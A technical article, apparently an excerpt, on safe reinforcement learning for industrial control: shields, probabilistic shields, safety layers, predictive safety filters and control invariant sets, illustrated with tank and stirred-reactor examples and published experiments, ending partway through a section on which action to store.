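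A shield built exactly this way also stops blocking actions as soon as the tank does something the model rules out. The game then moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the agent counts as having won and every action is permitted. Their reason is that the shield only has to work in plants that match the model. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as landing in the case of a drone. In a process plant, the fallback could be a backup controller, with the interlock behind it.

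The second problem is size. A shield for two tanks with separate valves would have to cover 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations, one for three tanks 216 million, and one for four about 130 billion. Könighofer and colleagues put the present limit at billions of states and expect real applications to need far more. If the tanks don't affect one another, each can have its own small shield. Connected units are harder. An engineer could treat the flow from one unit as an uncertain inflow to the next, but the shields would then block more actions.

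Designers can also shrink the model by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) did this for Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots while ghosts chase the player. The remaining dots affect the score but not the danger. Leaving them out shrank the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The researchers then looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately. The largest maze still took about six hours on a single processor core.

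In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score was higher with it. Jansen and colleagues explain that the shield's ten-step horizon is too short to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player. Such a horizon could also be too short for a plant with slow variables. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, ten control steps cover only six minutes, whereas the stripper in Alhazmi's run took hours to drain.

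### Accepting a small risk

As with the turbine, planning for the worst case can leave no safe states at all, for example if the tank's valve could stick open for any length of time. A probabilistic shield replaces the worst case with a probability. For each action, it calculates the lowest achievable risk of a violation within the next *h* steps:

$$p_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\ \min_{a'}\,p_{h-1}(s',a')$$

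*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state, and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. The shield blocks the action if *p*ₕ exceeds a threshold ε. Jansen and colleagues instead use a relative threshold, which permits an action if its risk is at most 1/δ times the lowest risk of any available action. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action carries a 1% risk, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

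Allowing a small amount of risk can improve learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions, but shields with ε = 0.03 and 0.05 let the agent learn faster and earn more reward than either a zero-risk shield or no shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that must not slip into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early in training with few violations.

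The threshold applies to each decision and assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, so the total risk can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a policy can keep the risk over four steps within 10% only if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield permits that action at every step, since the agent could always be careful from then on. If each use carried a 10% risk, four uses would bring the total to 34%.

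Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can remove this problem without some drawback. (MDPs are Markov decision processes, models in which chance and the chosen action together determine the next state.) In their example, chance sends the system to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and an unsafe one that always causes a failure, and the total risk of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one state meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the state that did not occur, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let the total risk exceed the limit.

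Heck and colleagues restrict the agent somewhat to keep the safety guarantee. Their shields take past decisions into account, and some gradually permit more actions as they process more recorded histories. In tests, these were considerably less restrictive than the other safe shields, but they may need a very large number of histories.

### Learning the shield from data

A probabilistic shield requires transition probabilities, but a new plant has few records from which to estimate them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning a range for each probability from observed transitions. The ranges contain the true values with a stated confidence, and the shield is computed for the worst values within them. In the paper's experiments, shields built on single best estimates sometimes failed to keep the agent safe. The safety guarantee of the robust shield holds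 only with the stated confidence, and the method still requires collecting transitions.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) have the agent collect the data for estimating the probabilities during training. The designer only has to list the states that can follow each action. The agent counts how often each state occurs after an action, and every 1,000 episodes the program updates the probabilities and calculates a new shield. At the start, with no data, every action looks unsafe, so the shield permits only those rated close to the safest.

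A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, so the agent never collects the data needed to tell them apart. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent explore by taking a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. When they limited these random actions to permitted ones, the reward did not change significantly in some simulations, but in two of the five the limit kept the agent from finding better routes.

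They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the finished policies in two of the simulations. In the first, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, and in the second it collects rewards near a gravity well.

| Simulation | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Two roads | Adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
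| Gravity well | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity well | Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity well | Calculated from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The adaptive shield prevented most of the failures, but in the gravity simulation the agent earned less than half the reward it earned with a shield that used the true probabilities. In an aircraft simulation, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the adaptive shield, although its threshold was 5%. When the shield's horizon was 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the riskier road and the failure rate returned to 40.1%.

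These results suggest that a learnt shield suits a simulator or a process where violations do little harm, and that the missing data should not be gathered by letting a reactor overheat. The open challenges that Könighofer and colleagues list include obtaining a reliable model and keeping guarantees valid as the environment changes. The applications they describe began with computer games and have only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving. A storage tank is easier to shield than a reactor because pipe sizes and pump capacities put firm bounds on its flows. In a reactor, the heat released depends on temperature and composition, which makes safe bounds harder to find. Many plant valves can also open to any degree, so a shield that checks each action in turn cannot list every position.

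## A stirred-tank reactor: changing unsafe actions as little as possible

If a valve can open to any degree, a program can calculate the limits of the safe range and change an unsafe proposed opening to the nearest safe one. This correction, called a safety filter, relies on a prediction of what the plant will do next.

### How a cooled reactor runs away

In a continuous stirred-tank reactor, reactant flows in and product flows out at the same rate while a stirrer keeps the contents uniform. If the reaction is exothermic, meaning that it releases heat, coolant in a surrounding jacket carries the heat away. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, simulated a 100-litre reactor of this type. Its state consists of the reactant concentration *c*ₐ, in moles per litre, and the temperature *T*, in kelvin. The agent sets the coolant temperature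 *T*꜀. With the paper's values inserted and time in minutes, the equations are:

$$\frac{dc_A}{dt}=(1-c_A)-k\,c_A\qquad \frac{dT}{dt}=(350-T)+209.2\,k\,c_A+2.09\,(T_c-T)\qquad k=7.2\times10^{10}\,e^{-8750/T}$$

The first term in each rate equation gives the effect of the feed, which arrives at 1 mole per litre and 350 K. The reaction uses up reactant at the rate *kc*ₐ and heats the mixture in proportion. The last term of the temperature equation is the cooling. The reaction is dangerous because *k* grows exponentially with temperature, while the cooling grows only linearly.

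The following figures are calculated from these equations. At 350 K, with a concentration of 0.5 and coolant at 300 K, the reaction heats the mixture by 104.6 K a minute and the coolant cools it by the same amount. If the mixture is 1 K warmer, the reaction heats it by 112.3 K a minute, but the coolant and the feed together cool it by only 107.7, so the temperature climbs by 4.6 K a minute. At 355 K it would climb by almost 29 K a minute. This accelerating rise is called thermal runaway. Near the balance point, a small deviation doubles about every 15 seconds if the coolant stays at 300 K.

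Colder coolant can stop the temperature from rising only if the reactant concentration is low enough. Bo and colleagues require the temperature to stay between 345 and 355 K and let the coolant vary between 285 and 315 K. At 350 K and a concentration of 0.5, the coldest coolant lowers the temperature by 31 K a minute. At the same temperature and a concentration of 0.8, the temperature rises by 31 K a minute even with the coldest coolant, and it passes 355 K after about seven seconds. This second state is unrecoverable, even though 350 K is the middle of the permitted range.

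### The smallest correction for the next step

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a simple safety filter for systems such as data-centre cooling and robots. They call it a safety layer. It uses a linear prediction of a safety variable *c*, such as the reactor temperature, one step ahead:

$$c(s_{t+1})\approx c(s_t)+g(s_t)^{\top}a_t$$

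The vector *g* gives the effect of each action on the safety variable. A small neural network calculates it from the current state, so the effect can differ between a hot reactor and a cool one. If the prediction for the proposed action *a* exceeds the limit *d*, the layer replaces it with the closest action that meets the limit:

$$a^{*}=a-\lambda g\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c+g^{\top}a-d}{g^{\top}g}\right)$$

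The formula follows from geometry. The actions that bring the prediction exactly to the limit form a plane (or a single point, if there is only one action). The shortest route to that plane is at right angles to it, along *g*, and λ is how far the action has to move in that direction. If the proposed action already meets the limit, λ is zero and the action goes through unchanged.

Suppose a reactor has a limit of 370 K and will reach 371 K at the next step if the cooling stays the same. Each extra percentage point of coolant flow lowers the next temperature by 0.4 K. (In the formula of Dalal and colleagues, *c* is the present temperature. Here it is the predicted 371 K, because a reactor can warm up without any change in the controls.) The agent proposes to cut the coolant by 5 points, which would raise the temperature to 373 K. This exceeds the limit by 3 K, so λ = 3/0.4² = 18.75, and the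 executed action is −5 + 18.75 × 0.4 = +2.5 points.

| Proposed change in coolant | Predicted temperature | Executed change |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 373.0 K | +2.5 points |
| 0 points | 371.0 K | +2.5 points |
| +2 points | 370.2 K | +2.5 points |
| +4 points | 369.4 K | +4 points |

Three different proposals lead to the same executed action, which creates a problem for learning that the next section covers.

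With more than one action, the layer corrects each in proportion to its effect on the temperature. Suppose the agent also controls the feed, and each extra point of feed raises the temperature by 0.2 K. If the agent proposes 5 points less coolant and 5 points more feed, the predicted temperature is 374 K. The layer changes the proposal to 3 points more coolant and 1 point more feed, which lowers the prediction to exactly 370 K.

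The calculation takes almost no time, but it is exact only if at most one safety limit requires a correction at any moment. If temperature and pressure both exceed their limits, a numerical solver has to find the smallest correction. The formula also doesn't check whether the valve can carry out the result. For example, it may call for the valve to open by another 2.5 percentage points when it is already 99% open.

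Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent moved a ball within a bounded space or steered a spaceship between walls. They trained ten agents on each task and recorded no violations with the layer. Agents that were instead penalised for coming close to a wall kept hitting the walls at all six widths of the penalty zone that the researchers tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learnt to reach the target. The researchers counted violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode, so the counts don't directly measure violations during training.

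To train the safety layer to predict the effect of actions, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, stopping each episode when it broke a limit. A real reactor can't be run until it breaks its limits. Dalal and colleagues suggest setting a cautious limit below the real one and having a conservative controller take over when the plant reaches it. Existing plant records could also provide training data, but they may not be varied enough. When the researchers kept one random action for a whole episode instead of choosing a new one at each step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. Records from a plant under steady control usually vary even less.

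### When cooling acts late

The safety layer checks only the next step, so it fails if an action takes more than one step to have an effect. Suppose the reactor is at 367 K and warming by 1 K per step. A change in coolant has no effect for two steps, then has its full effect of 0.4 K per point on the third. The agent proposes to cut the coolant by 5 points.

The next temperature will be 368 K whatever the agent does, so the layer allows the cut. One step later, the prediction is 369 K and the layer still makes no correction. When the reactor reaches 369 K, the prediction jumps to 372 K because the cut is about to take effect. Extra coolant ordered now would arrive two steps too late. The correction also can't be computed, because the one-step effect *g* is zero and the formula for λ requires dividing by zero. If the network had instead learnt an effect of 0.01 K per point, the correction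 would be 200 extra points of coolant.

Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough. They allow for inertia with a safety margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer began correcting it at 0.1 and 0.9. A margin helps when an action has both immediate and delayed effects, but not in the delay example, where the layer predicts no effect from coolant and so can't calculate a useful correction wherever the limit is set. A longer prediction step would include the delayed effect, but the agent would act less often and the temperature could exceed the limit between steps.

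### Requiring a safe way back

A more general remedy is to look further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed the predictive safety filter, which executes an action only if a model of the plant shows a safe way to continue afterwards. It borrows its method from MPC. At each step it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S$$

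Here *a* is the proposed action, *x*₀ is the current state and *f* is the model. The filter looks for a plan of *N* actions *u* that keeps the states within the limits *X* and the actions within the limits *U*. The plan must end in a terminal set *S*, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For a reactor, *S* could be a small region around a stable operating point at a low temperature. Among such plans, the filter chooses the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. In the delay example, a filter that plans at least three steps ahead would predict 372 K while the reactor is still at 367 K and would reject the cut.

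The filter executes only the first action and then plans again:

1. If it finds a new plan of *N* steps, it executes the first action of that plan.
2. If it doesn't, it looks for a plan of *N* − 1 steps. One must exist if the model is exact, because the rest of the previous plan still leads to *S*. After further failures it shortens the plan again.
3. If it has still found no new full-length plan when the old one runs out, the plant is in *S* and the known controller takes over.

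The safety function for the gas turbine also checked whether the plant could recover after an action, but it assumed a single fixed backup controller. The predictive filter computes a new recovery plan for each proposed action, so it can allow actions from which a fixed controller would fail to recover.

Models are never exact, so Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan, where errors have had more time to build up. They reduce each limit at step *i* by the fraction

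$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

where ε depends on the size of the model error, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a controller can correct a deviation. In their test they used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. These values reduce the limits by 2% for the first planned step, about 20% for the tenth and 38% for the twentieth. By the 58th step, no permitted states would be left. A slow process that needs long plans therefore also needs an accurate model.

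The filter can also restrict its plans to regions where the model is reliable, so the agent moves into unfamiliar regions only as new data improve the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if their assumptions hold and the filter finds a plan at the start, the plant has at least a chosen probability of staying within its limits at all times. This guarantee is much stronger than one that applies the same probability to each step separately, which would allow violations to accumulate.

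The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum, which the agent had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and started with data only from around the hanging position. The agent succeeded after eight episodes, with no violations, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. A pendulum has only two state variables and responds at once, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on larger or slower plants.

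### Calculating the safe set in advance

The predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Bo and colleagues do most of this work before training by calculating a control invariant set, a set of states in which some permitted action can always keep the reactor. They describe the set with linear inequalities, *Ax* ≤ *b*, so checking whether a predicted state lies inside it takes only a few multiplications.

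For the reactor, they calculated the largest such set, which covers every temperature from 345 to 355 K but only some concentrations. The concentrations are limited because, according to the equations, even the coldest coolant can't stop the temperature from rising at 355 K if the concentration is above about 0.51. At 345 K, even the warmest coolant can't stop it from falling if the concentration is below about 0.40.

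The agent first trains on a simulated reactor, and the set enters this offline training in three places:

- **Reward:** the agent receives 10,000 points if the next state is inside the set and loses 1,000 if it isn't.
- **Starting states:** every episode begins inside the set, so the agent doesn't practise in states from which nothing can save the reactor.
- **Resets:** if an action takes the reactor out of the set, the simulator returns it to the previous state and the agent tries again.

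Resetting a reactor is possible only in a simulation, where leaving the set does no harm. When the agent later controls the actual plant, a safety supervisor program uses the model to predict the next state for each action the agent proposes. If that state is inside the set, the supervisor executes the action. If it isn't, the agent receives the penalty for the *predicted* outcome, updates its policy and proposes another action for the same state. If a fixed number of attempts fail, the supervisor executes a safe action from a backup table prepared in advance.

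The supervisor therefore doesn't look for the smallest correction. Bo and colleagues object that a filter may replace a proposed action with one that performs poorly, because it considers only safety. Their method changes the policy, so the agent should propose fewer unsafe actions in future. But the agent may not learn a safe action in time, and the backup action used instead may also perform poorly.

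### The reactor experiment

Bo and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, to train 20 agents for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each. They then tested each policy without the supervisor on another 10,000 episodes and counted an episode as a failure if the reactor left the set. For comparison, they trained agents whose rewards, starting states and resets used only the physical limits.

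| Training episodes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with the set | 8.42% | 8.30% | 6.55% | 5.52% | 4.84% |
| Failures without the set | 34.30% | 25.84% | 19.83% | 16.56% | 14.58% |

Agents trained with the set failed less often after 10,000 episodes than the others did after 50,000. The experiment changed the reward, the starting states and the resets together, so it doesn't show which of them helped most.

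The agents' failure rates also varied widely around the average. The best of the 20 agents failed in 0.02% of episodes and the worst in 13.90%, and nine failed in more than 10%. All 20 had trained in the same way, so a plant owner who trained one agent could easily get a poor one. Offline training alone was not enough to make the policies safe.

The researchers ran an agent with a failure rate of 7.91%, close to the average, for 10,000 episodes with the supervisor, and the reactor never left the set. The agent also learnt from the rejected proposals, and when it was later tested without the supervisor, its failure rate was 0.02%.

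Perfect safety is unsurprising here because the supervisor's model was identical to the simulated reactor. The researchers prove that the method always keeps the reactor in the set if the agent continues to explore and has unlimited attempts to find a safe action. A real controller has only a few seconds, so in practice the guarantee depends on the backup table containing a safe action for every state in which learning fails.

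### Disturbances in the feed

Bo and colleagues next let the feed's concentration vary by up to 0.1 moles per litre and its temperature by up to 2 K. Some states in the original set were no longer safe under these disturbances, so the researchers calculated a smaller set, called a robust control invariant set, from which the reactor can recover under any disturbance within these limits. Offline training with this set for 10,000 episodes produced a failure rate of 6.41%.

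The supervisor also needs a stricter check, because one predicted state no longer describes everything that may happen. For each proposed action, it looks for the disturbance that would push the reactor furthest towards or beyond a boundary of the set:

$$J^{*}=\max_{w\in W}\ \max_i\,\big(A\hat{x}_{k+1}-b\big)_i$$

Here *w* is the disturbance, *W* is its permitted range, *x̂*ₖ₊₁ is the predicted next state and *i* indexes the boundaries. If *J*\* is above zero, some disturbance in *W* would take the reactor out of the set, so the supervisor rejects the action.

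With this check, the reactor stayed in the robust set in all 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor used the same set but ignored disturbances in its prediction, the reactor left the set in 28 episodes, or 0.28%. The worst-case check was therefore necessary, although the simpler one caught most unsafe actions.

Each check took 0.20 seconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for a reactor that needs a decision every six seconds. Each retraining update of the policy needs ten checks and takes about two seconds, so the agent has time for only two updates before the supervisor must use the backup table.

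An agent can also be trained to pursue an economic goal while staying in the set. Bo and colleagues trained one agent to convert more reactant and another to do so while keeping the temperature between 348 and 352 K. Over 500 episodes, the first scored 2.2% higher and the second 3.4% higher than an agent trained only to stay in the set, and all three stayed inside it. But neither economic agent settled near the best steady state, which is at 354.98 K, just below the temperature limit. The researchers suggest that the penalty for leaving the set made the agents avoid its boundary. So an agent may not operate close to a limit even when the supervisor allows it.

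### Training the critic to favour stability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, by Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), avoids both the invariant set and the extra optimisation. The method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is positive away from the target and decreases as the plant approaches it. If such a function exists, the plant settles at the target.

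The researchers build this function from the agent's critic. Their reward is the negative squared distance from the temperature setpoint, so the expected future reward *Q* should be negative and rise towards zero as the reactor approaches the setpoint. Its opposite, −*Q*, then behaves like a Lyapunov function. For three of the four algorithms they tested, they add two penalties to the critic's training error:

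$$\lambda_1\max(0,\,Q)+\lambda_2\max(0,\,Q_{\text{prev}}-Q)$$

The λ₁ penalty discourages positive values, and the λ₂ penalty is meant to discourage values that fall over time. Neither penalty requires a model of the reactor or adds any calculation after training.

The tests used a simulated cooled reactor whose setpoint changed halfway through each run. Without the penalties, two of the four algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), overshot the new temperature considerably and then oscillated. Adding the penalties reduced overshoot and variability for all four, and most scored higher. MPC with a perfect model served as the upper benchmark for performance.

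The improvement may not come from Lyapunov stability. The paper defines *Q*ₚᵣₑᵥ as the critic's value for the same data at the previous *training update*, so the λ₂ penalty compares two versions of the critic instead of the critic's values at two moments in the reactor's operation. In the formula for PPO, the fourth algorithm, both penalties have the opposite sign from the one the text describes, which may be a misprint. The penalties may simply make the critic change more smoothly, which would be useful but would not guarantee stability.

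Torraca Neto and colleagues also state that their method is designed for stability, not for keeping the process within safety limits. A reactor can briefly overheat and still settle at its setpoint. The method doesn't block dangerous actions during training either, so it can't replace a safety filter, though an agent could use both. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control*, a 2023 conference paper, tries to address the first limitation by designing the reward so that the critic's function represents safety as well as stability.

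### A laboratory test

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. But in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter on a physical laboratory system, which was nonlinear and had one degree of freedom. They also count unrecoverable states as unsafe.

The method combines the two approaches described above. Before training, MPC calculations determine which combinations of state and action are safe, taking future steps into account. During training and afterwards, a filter uses this set to change each unsafe action the agent proposes into a safe one. The researchers do the MPC calculations in advance because doing them at every step is often too slow for fast control loops. They report that the agent explored successfully on the device and that its policy converged.

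The test shows that such a filter can work with real sensors and motors, which no simulation can establish. It is weaker evidence about reactors, because a device with one type of movement has few state variables and its mechanics are easier to model than a chemical reaction whose rate depends exponentially on temperature.

### When the model is wrong

Like the tank's shield, a filter with an incorrect model can approve a dangerous action. Deposits on a reactor's jacket wall, for example, gradually reduce heat transfer. In the reactor of Bo and colleagues, at 355 K with a concentration of 0.5 and the coldest coolant, the temperature falls by 2.7 K a minute according to the original equations. If the wall transfers 20% less heat than in the model, the temperature instead rises by about 27 K a minute. A filter with the old model would approve the action, and six seconds later the reactor would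 be more than 2 K above its limit. Retraining the agent would not help, because the filter would still check every proposed action against the incorrect model.

A robust set protects against errors only up to the size the designer assumed. In the disturbance experiment, the simulator drew its disturbances from exactly the range used to calculate the set, so the results don't show what happens when that range is too small. Finding the right range is difficult. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which tested an MPC-based filter on a small quadrotor drone, compared predicted and actual states during test flights and used the largest difference as its bound, which a later flight could exceed.

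They also softened the filter's limits on the drone's state so that the solver could always return an answer. This improved their simulations and made the physical experiments possible, but it also lets the filter exceed those limits for a penalty in its optimization. A plant engineer faces the same choice between strict and soft limits, and the plant still needs its interlock either way. With strict limits, the filter may find no permitted action after an unexpected disturbance, while with soft ones it always provides an action, but that action may be unsafe.

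A thermometer reading of 350 K fits both the recoverable state with a concentration of 0.5 and the unrecoverable one with 0.8, so the supervisor also needs to know the concentration. If the plant measures it only occasionally, the supervisor has to estimate it between measurements, and an error in the estimate has the same effect as an error in the model.

### When the plant is too large

The reactor has two state variables. Bo and colleagues assume that an invariant set is available for the process, but they acknowledge that constructing one is not trivial and that process plants are typically nonlinear, tightly connected and large.

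The supervisor works with any control invariant set, not only the largest, so a designer can use a smaller one, but the supervisor will then reject some safe actions. A neural network can also learn an approximate set from data, but Bo and colleagues warn that an inaccurate approximation may undermine the safety guarantee.

The predictive filter partly avoids the problem because it doesn't need the whole set. It needs only a terminal set, which can be a small region around a stable operating point, and a plan that leads there from the current state. But it must solve a nonlinear optimisation problem within every control interval, and that problem grows with the number of variables and the length of the plan. The simple safety layer of Dalal and colleagues needs much less computation, but it doesn't necessarily scale to harder tasks either. *Safety Filtering While Training* reports that it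 failed to learn the drone tasks at all, and attributes this to the number of variables and the difficulty of keeping the drone safe.

A plant with a model good enough for a predictive filter could also use that model for MPC, without a learning agent. Wabersich and Zeilinger answer that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well. A rough model with generous error bounds may be enough to find a way back to a safe state, even if it is too inaccurate to find the most profitable operating point. The agent can then learn to find that point from experience. This argument is strongest for a plant that normally operates far from its limits. In the reactor of Bo and colleagues, the best steady state is only 0.02 K below the temperature limit, so a filter with generous error bounds would keep the agent away from that state.

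## What the agent learns when its proposed action is not the one executed

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward results from the action the policy chose. When a safety filter changes that action, the reward results from the executed action, but the learning algorithm still adjusts the policy that chose the proposed one.

In the coolant example, the safety layer increased the coolant by 2.5 percentage points whether the agent proposed cutting it by 5 points or leaving it unchanged. The reactor reached the same temperature and the agent earned the same reward either way, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer either proposal and no sign that both were unsafe.

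A shield that gives the agent a list of permitted actions in advance avoids the problem, because the agent proposes only actions that the plant will execute. The problem arises with methods that correct an action after the agent proposes it, such as the safety layer and the predictive safety filter.

### Action aliasing

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term action aliasing for when several proposed actions become the same executed action, so the agent can't tell them apart. They study filters that, like the safety layer, execute the safe action nearest to the proposed one. If several unsafe proposals lie on the same line perpendicular to the boundary of the safe range, these filters move them all to the same point.

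With a single action, such as the coolant flow, the boundary is one point, and every unsafe proposal is moved to it. The agent loses only part of the information when it controls two actions. The table uses the earlier reactor in which the agent also controls the feed. Each point of coolant lowers the temperature by 0.4 K, each point of feed raises it by 0.2 K, and the limit is 370 K.

| Proposed coolant | Proposed feed | Predicted temperature | Executed coolant | Executed feed |
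|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 371 K | +3 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | 372 K | +3 | +1 |
| −5 | +5 | 374 K | +3 | +1 |
| −4 | +7 | 374 K | +4 | +3 |

Three of these proposals lead to the same action, although they would exceed the limit by 1, 2 and 4 K. The proposal in the bottom row leads to more coolant and more feed. From differences like this, the agent can learn how to trade feed against coolant while staying at the limit, but not whether it would do better to move away from the limit.

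To find that out, the agent has to propose an action inside the safe range, which may take a long time. Suppose the policy in the single-action example proposes −5 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 2 points. If the reactor stayed in the same state, the agent would propose more than +2.5 about once every 11,000 steps. At 100 steps an hour, that is once every five days or so.

### Correction in the plant or in the policy

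Designers can fit a filter into the learning algorithm in two ways. A plant-side correction treats the filter as part of the plant and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The critic estimates the value of *proposed* actions, so it has to learn from the data that proposals of −5 and 0 have the same effect on the plant. A policy-side correction treats the filter as the last stage of the policy. The critic estimates the value of *executed* actions, and the algorithm calculates how the executed action changes with the proposal.

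Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs. For some algorithms, the two designs also produce the same updates at every step if they start from the same initial values. One example is A2C, whose policy samples its actions from a distribution and whose critic rates only states.

The designs do differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives one definite action for each state and whose critic rates combinations of state and action. TD3 changes the policy in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. With a policy-side correction, it multiplies this direction by the sensitivity of the filter. For the safety layer with one active limit, the sensitivity follows from the correction formula given earlier:

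$$\frac{\partial a^{*}}{\partial a}=I-\frac{g\,g^{\top}}{g^{\top}g}$$

Here *a* is the proposed action, *a*\* the executed action, *g* the effect of each action on the temperature and *I* the identity matrix. With coolant as the only action, the result is zero, so the policy doesn't change at all. With coolant and feed, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by (−2, +1), the direction that separates the aliased proposals in the table, gives zero, so every update loses any improvement in that direction. If the temperature and pressure limits both apply at once, the safe range can have a corner, and with two actions all the information is lost there.

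With a plant-side correction, the loss of gradient occurs in the critic. A perfect critic would give all aliased proposals the same value, so its estimate would be flat along the line back to the safe range. But neural networks rarely fit their data perfectly, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that the critic's errors may help by leaving a slope for the policy to follow. The zeros in the gradient of a policy-side correction are exact, however good the critic is.

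In an illustrative experiment, critics were trained for one fixed state of a simulated drone, and the policy was then updated 50 times. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With a plant-side correction, the proposed actions stayed outside the safe range, and the corrected actions would still have missed the best one. With a policy-side correction, the policy didn't improve in the direction of the correction and also missed the best action.

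They then compared full training on a pendulum, a drone, a vehicle that had to avoid obstacles, and a heating system that had to balance room temperature against electricity cost. With A2C, the two designs performed identically, as the theory predicts. With TD3, the plant-side correction did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several policy-side training runs failed to converge.

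### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. With a fixed penalty, the agent can learn that a proposal was unsafe but not which way to change it. Making the penalty grow with the size of the correction provides that direction by restoring the missing slope in the reward. The table shows two common forms for the coolant example, before they are multiplied by a weight *w* that the designer chooses.

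| Proposed change | Executed change | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +2.5 points | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| 0 points | +2.5 points | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| +2 points | +2.5 points | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +4 points | +4 points | 0 | 0 |

The squared distance and the plain distance both rank the three aliased proposals correctly. The squared distance pushes most strongly on proposals far from safe and barely on those near the limit, while the plain distance pushes equally on all of them.

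With these penalties, the agent learns about a limit without breaking it, because the filter has already prevented the violation. The agent incurred the penalty discussed in the first section only after the plant had exceeded a limit. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents with proportional penalties often outperform agents with a fixed penalty or none, and the experiments in *Safety Filtering While Training* confirmed this on a physical drone.

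A penalty in the reward can't fix the learning problem caused by a policy-side correction, because the filter's output still doesn't respond to some changes in the proposed action. Designers can instead add the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the policy's training loss. This moves unsafe proposals to the boundary of the safe range but no further, since the distance is zero there. It also doesn't account for corrections that the present action may lead to later. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates all the future penalties that follow from a proposed action. It can move the policy's proposals into the interior of the safe range.

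With these remedies, policy-side TD3 improved on all four tasks, and the better of the two remedies always matched or beat a plant-side correction with a penalty. But training took 3 to 12 times as long because it required calculating the filter's sensitivity. The comparison also used the best of four weights for each method, and a plant owner can't try four weights on a working reactor. The choice of weight can matter a great deal, since large weights made the plant-side agent significantly worse on the pendulum.

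In principle, a penalty need not reduce performance, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the action that the filter would have executed anyway. But when the best action lies exactly on the limit, exploration noise makes about half of the proposals around it unsafe. These incur the penalty, so the agent may do better by staying slightly inside the limit. This may explain the results on the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. All the remedies made A2C slightly worse there, and policy-side TD3 did better with the simple distance term than with the penalty critic. Many plants resemble this task because their most profitable operating point is also close to a limit.

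### Which action to store

Learning algorithms train on records of the state, action, reward and next state at each step. The designer has to decide whether to record the proposed or the executed action, and published methods appear to differ. The right choice depends on what the record will be used to train.

| Component | Action to record |
|---|---|
| Policy in PPO or A2C | Proposed |
| Critic that rates only states | Neither |
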